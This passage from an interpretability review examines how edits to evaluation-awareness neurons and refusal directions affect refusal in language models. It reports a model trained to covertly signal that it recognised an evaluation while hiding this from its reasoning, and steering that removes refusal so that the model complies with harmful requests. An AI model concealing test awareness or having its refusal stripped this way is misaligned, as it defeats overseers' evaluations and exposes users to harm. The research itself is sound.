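The edit was fat-handed because it was aimed at awareness, but about half of its effect on refusal came from writing directly to the refusal direction. The model's weights support this. Output vectors strongly aligned with the refusal direction were about four times as common among the 30,000 selected neurons as among random neurons, although only 111 of the selected neurons had one.

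The share for unstated awareness is an upper bound, because it includes everything the other two columns miss. An average over refused and answered prompts may not capture every direction that affects refusal, and the effect of any direction it misses is counted as unstated awareness. Using one refusal direction from layer 44, instead of a separate one for each layer, gave direct shares of 35% and 55%.

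Random sampling also makes the split slightly less accurate. An unusually high share of the replies that mentioned a test were refusals (93.5%), so some of them would probably have become answers in a fresh run even without an edit. Those replies would appear under missing text in the table. The values in that column are small, so the error is probably no more than a few percentage points.

It is harder to tell whether the direct write bypasses awareness, because the table separates routes from the edit to refusal, and the routes from awareness to refusal could be different. If these neurons help the model recognise a test, writing to the refusal direction may be how recognition leads to refusal. One could check this by changing only the signs of evaluation in a prompt and measuring whether the neurons write more strongly along the refusal direction.

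The split comes from one model, and choosing neurons by contrast may have selected some that respond to particular words. Nobody can yet measure unstated awareness well enough to test that route separately. When Feng and colleagues fixed 30,000 selected neurons, their probe's score on prompts fell by 1.98, but it also fell by 1.07 when they fixed random ones.

Donnelly and colleagues tested such probes on a Qwen model that they had trained to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. None of their ten linear probes or two other kinds of method reliably predicted the sign. But the sign may not be a good label for suspicion of a safety test. With a system prompt meant to elicit it, the sign appeared in responses to 99.7% of exam questions from the MMLU benchmark but only 5.0% of harmful requests from HarmBench.

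### Which parts of attention carry a refusal vector

Path tests are easier when the intermediate is part of the network, because a researcher can record it exactly. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) traces refusal vectors through Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, concentrating on attention. Attention scores determine how much each token takes from earlier tokens, and attention values determine what it takes.

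At each step, the researchers ran the model without steering and recorded all its attention scores. They then ran it on the same text with steering, but held the scores at their unsteered levels. Any effect that remained could not depend on a change in the attention scores. They repeated this procedure with the value vectors.

Subtracting the refusal vector made Gemma comply with 80% of harmful requests. With the attention scores frozen, it still complied with 74%, but with the values frozen it complied with only 6%. Averaged over the three models and both steering directions, freezing the scores weakened the effect by 8.83 percentage points and freezing the values weakened it by 64 points. Refusal steering therefore works mainly by changing what attention copies between tokens.

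The researchers also compared vectors found by different methods in Gemma and Llama. The cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but the connections that carried their effects overlapped by roughly 90% or more. The connections that mattered for one vector also carried most of another's effect. This suggests that different vectors can produce refusal through largely the same connections, at least when researchers add them at the same layer.

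These results describe how steering spreads through the model. They don't show that the model uses the same route when it refuses a harmful request without steering, because Cheng and colleagues compared steered and unsteered runs on the same prompts. Comparing unsteered runs on harmful and harmless prompts while freezing the same connections would test that. They also studied only refusal, at one layer per model, and did not examine the feed-forward parts in detail.

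### Edits that open an unused route

An edit can even work through a route that the model doesn't use on ordinary inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrated this with a network that copies a number x. It has three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Only the third carries x to the output.

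In the run for x = 1, h is (1, 0, 1). Replacing its component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the component from the run for x = 5 changes the hidden units to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output the network would give for an input of 5, even though the third unit, which normally carries the input, still holds 1. The edit used the variation in the first unit to activate the second.

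Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model read unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John visit a shop and John hands some milk to someone, and the correct next word was the other person's name, "Mary". They searched one feed-forward layer for the direction whose replacement best switched the model's preference between the names. Replacing the component along that direction reduced the preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average, whereas replacing the layer's entire activation increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that later computations ignore, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test, which fell from 140.7% to 127.5%.

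Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that this test also rejects the third unit in the small network, although that unit does carry the input. By their calculation, removing the ignored part cuts the third unit's effect from 4 to 0.8. The effect falls because, unlike Makelov and colleagues, they didn't rescale the remaining part to length one. With rescaling, the third unit keeps its whole effect, but so does the supposedly illusory direction, because both are left pointing along (0, 2, 1). Either way, the test doesn't single out the third unit as the genuine one, so the objection stands for this network.

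Wu and colleagues also found the GPT-2 evidence weak, because replacing the direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They regard such effects as facts about how the network represents information, not as illusions. That is a reasonable view of what the network can do, but it doesn't explain why one direction in a layer should have a larger effect than the whole layer.

Tanyel and Ayvaz explain this by showing that the effects of perpendicular parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In the small network, replacing the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the output by 4, replacing the one along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4, and replacing the third unit raises it by 4, so replacing everything raises it by 4. Searches that reward a larger effect tend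 to pick parts whose effects the rest would normally cancel. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the goal of such a search, from a larger effect to the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared.

A difference in means is less exposed to this problem because it isn't computed from the model's output. It can still activate a path the model doesn't normally use if the edit is too large. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common edits, including ones based on a difference in means, moved activations away from those that real inputs produce. This is harmless if the change doesn't affect later layers, but otherwise the edit can produce the expected answer through a different mechanism from the one the model normally uses.

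In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) looked for a way to detect such cases. They planted extra pathways in four language models that were inactive on every test prompt but could respond to an edit. By switching a pathway off, they could check whether a successful edit had depended on it. The distance between an edited activation and the nearest natural one did not help them detect these edits. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", edits that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than edits that didn't.

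Liu and Chen had better results with a test further along the path, in which they held later neurons within the ranges they normally take when the model gives the same answer and measured how much of the edit's effect disappeared. The test identified most planted pathways that pushed individual neurons out of range, but it was unreliable when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination of values was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5 7B, about 30% did for one grammar task, but only with directions found by a search that excluded the main directions of variation and the direction that normally carries the answer.

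### What path tests add and assume

A path test can establish which intermediate variable mediates an edit's effect on behaviour, which addition and ablation cannot do. A claim that awareness affects refusal needs this kind of evidence. The test requires a good measure of the intermediate variable and a way to hold it fixed without disturbing anything else. As with any patching, the frozen value may be inconsistent with the rest of the run.

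Dividing an effect into shares also assumes that the routes don't depend on each other. Suppose refusal requires both the edit X and the intermediate M, and the edit normally switches M on. The direct and indirect effects are then both zero, although the total effect is a refusal every time.

Routes can also overlap. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, adding the refusal vector left Llama answering only 3% of harmless requests, so the vector could have stopped at most 97% of them. Freezing the attention values reversed 96 points of this effect. In a separate run, removing the vector from the inputs to the feed-forward parts reversed 50 points. The two add up to more than the whole effect because the attention values and the feed-forward parts feed into each other. When routes overlap, reporting what each experiment reversed is clearer than giving each route a percentage.
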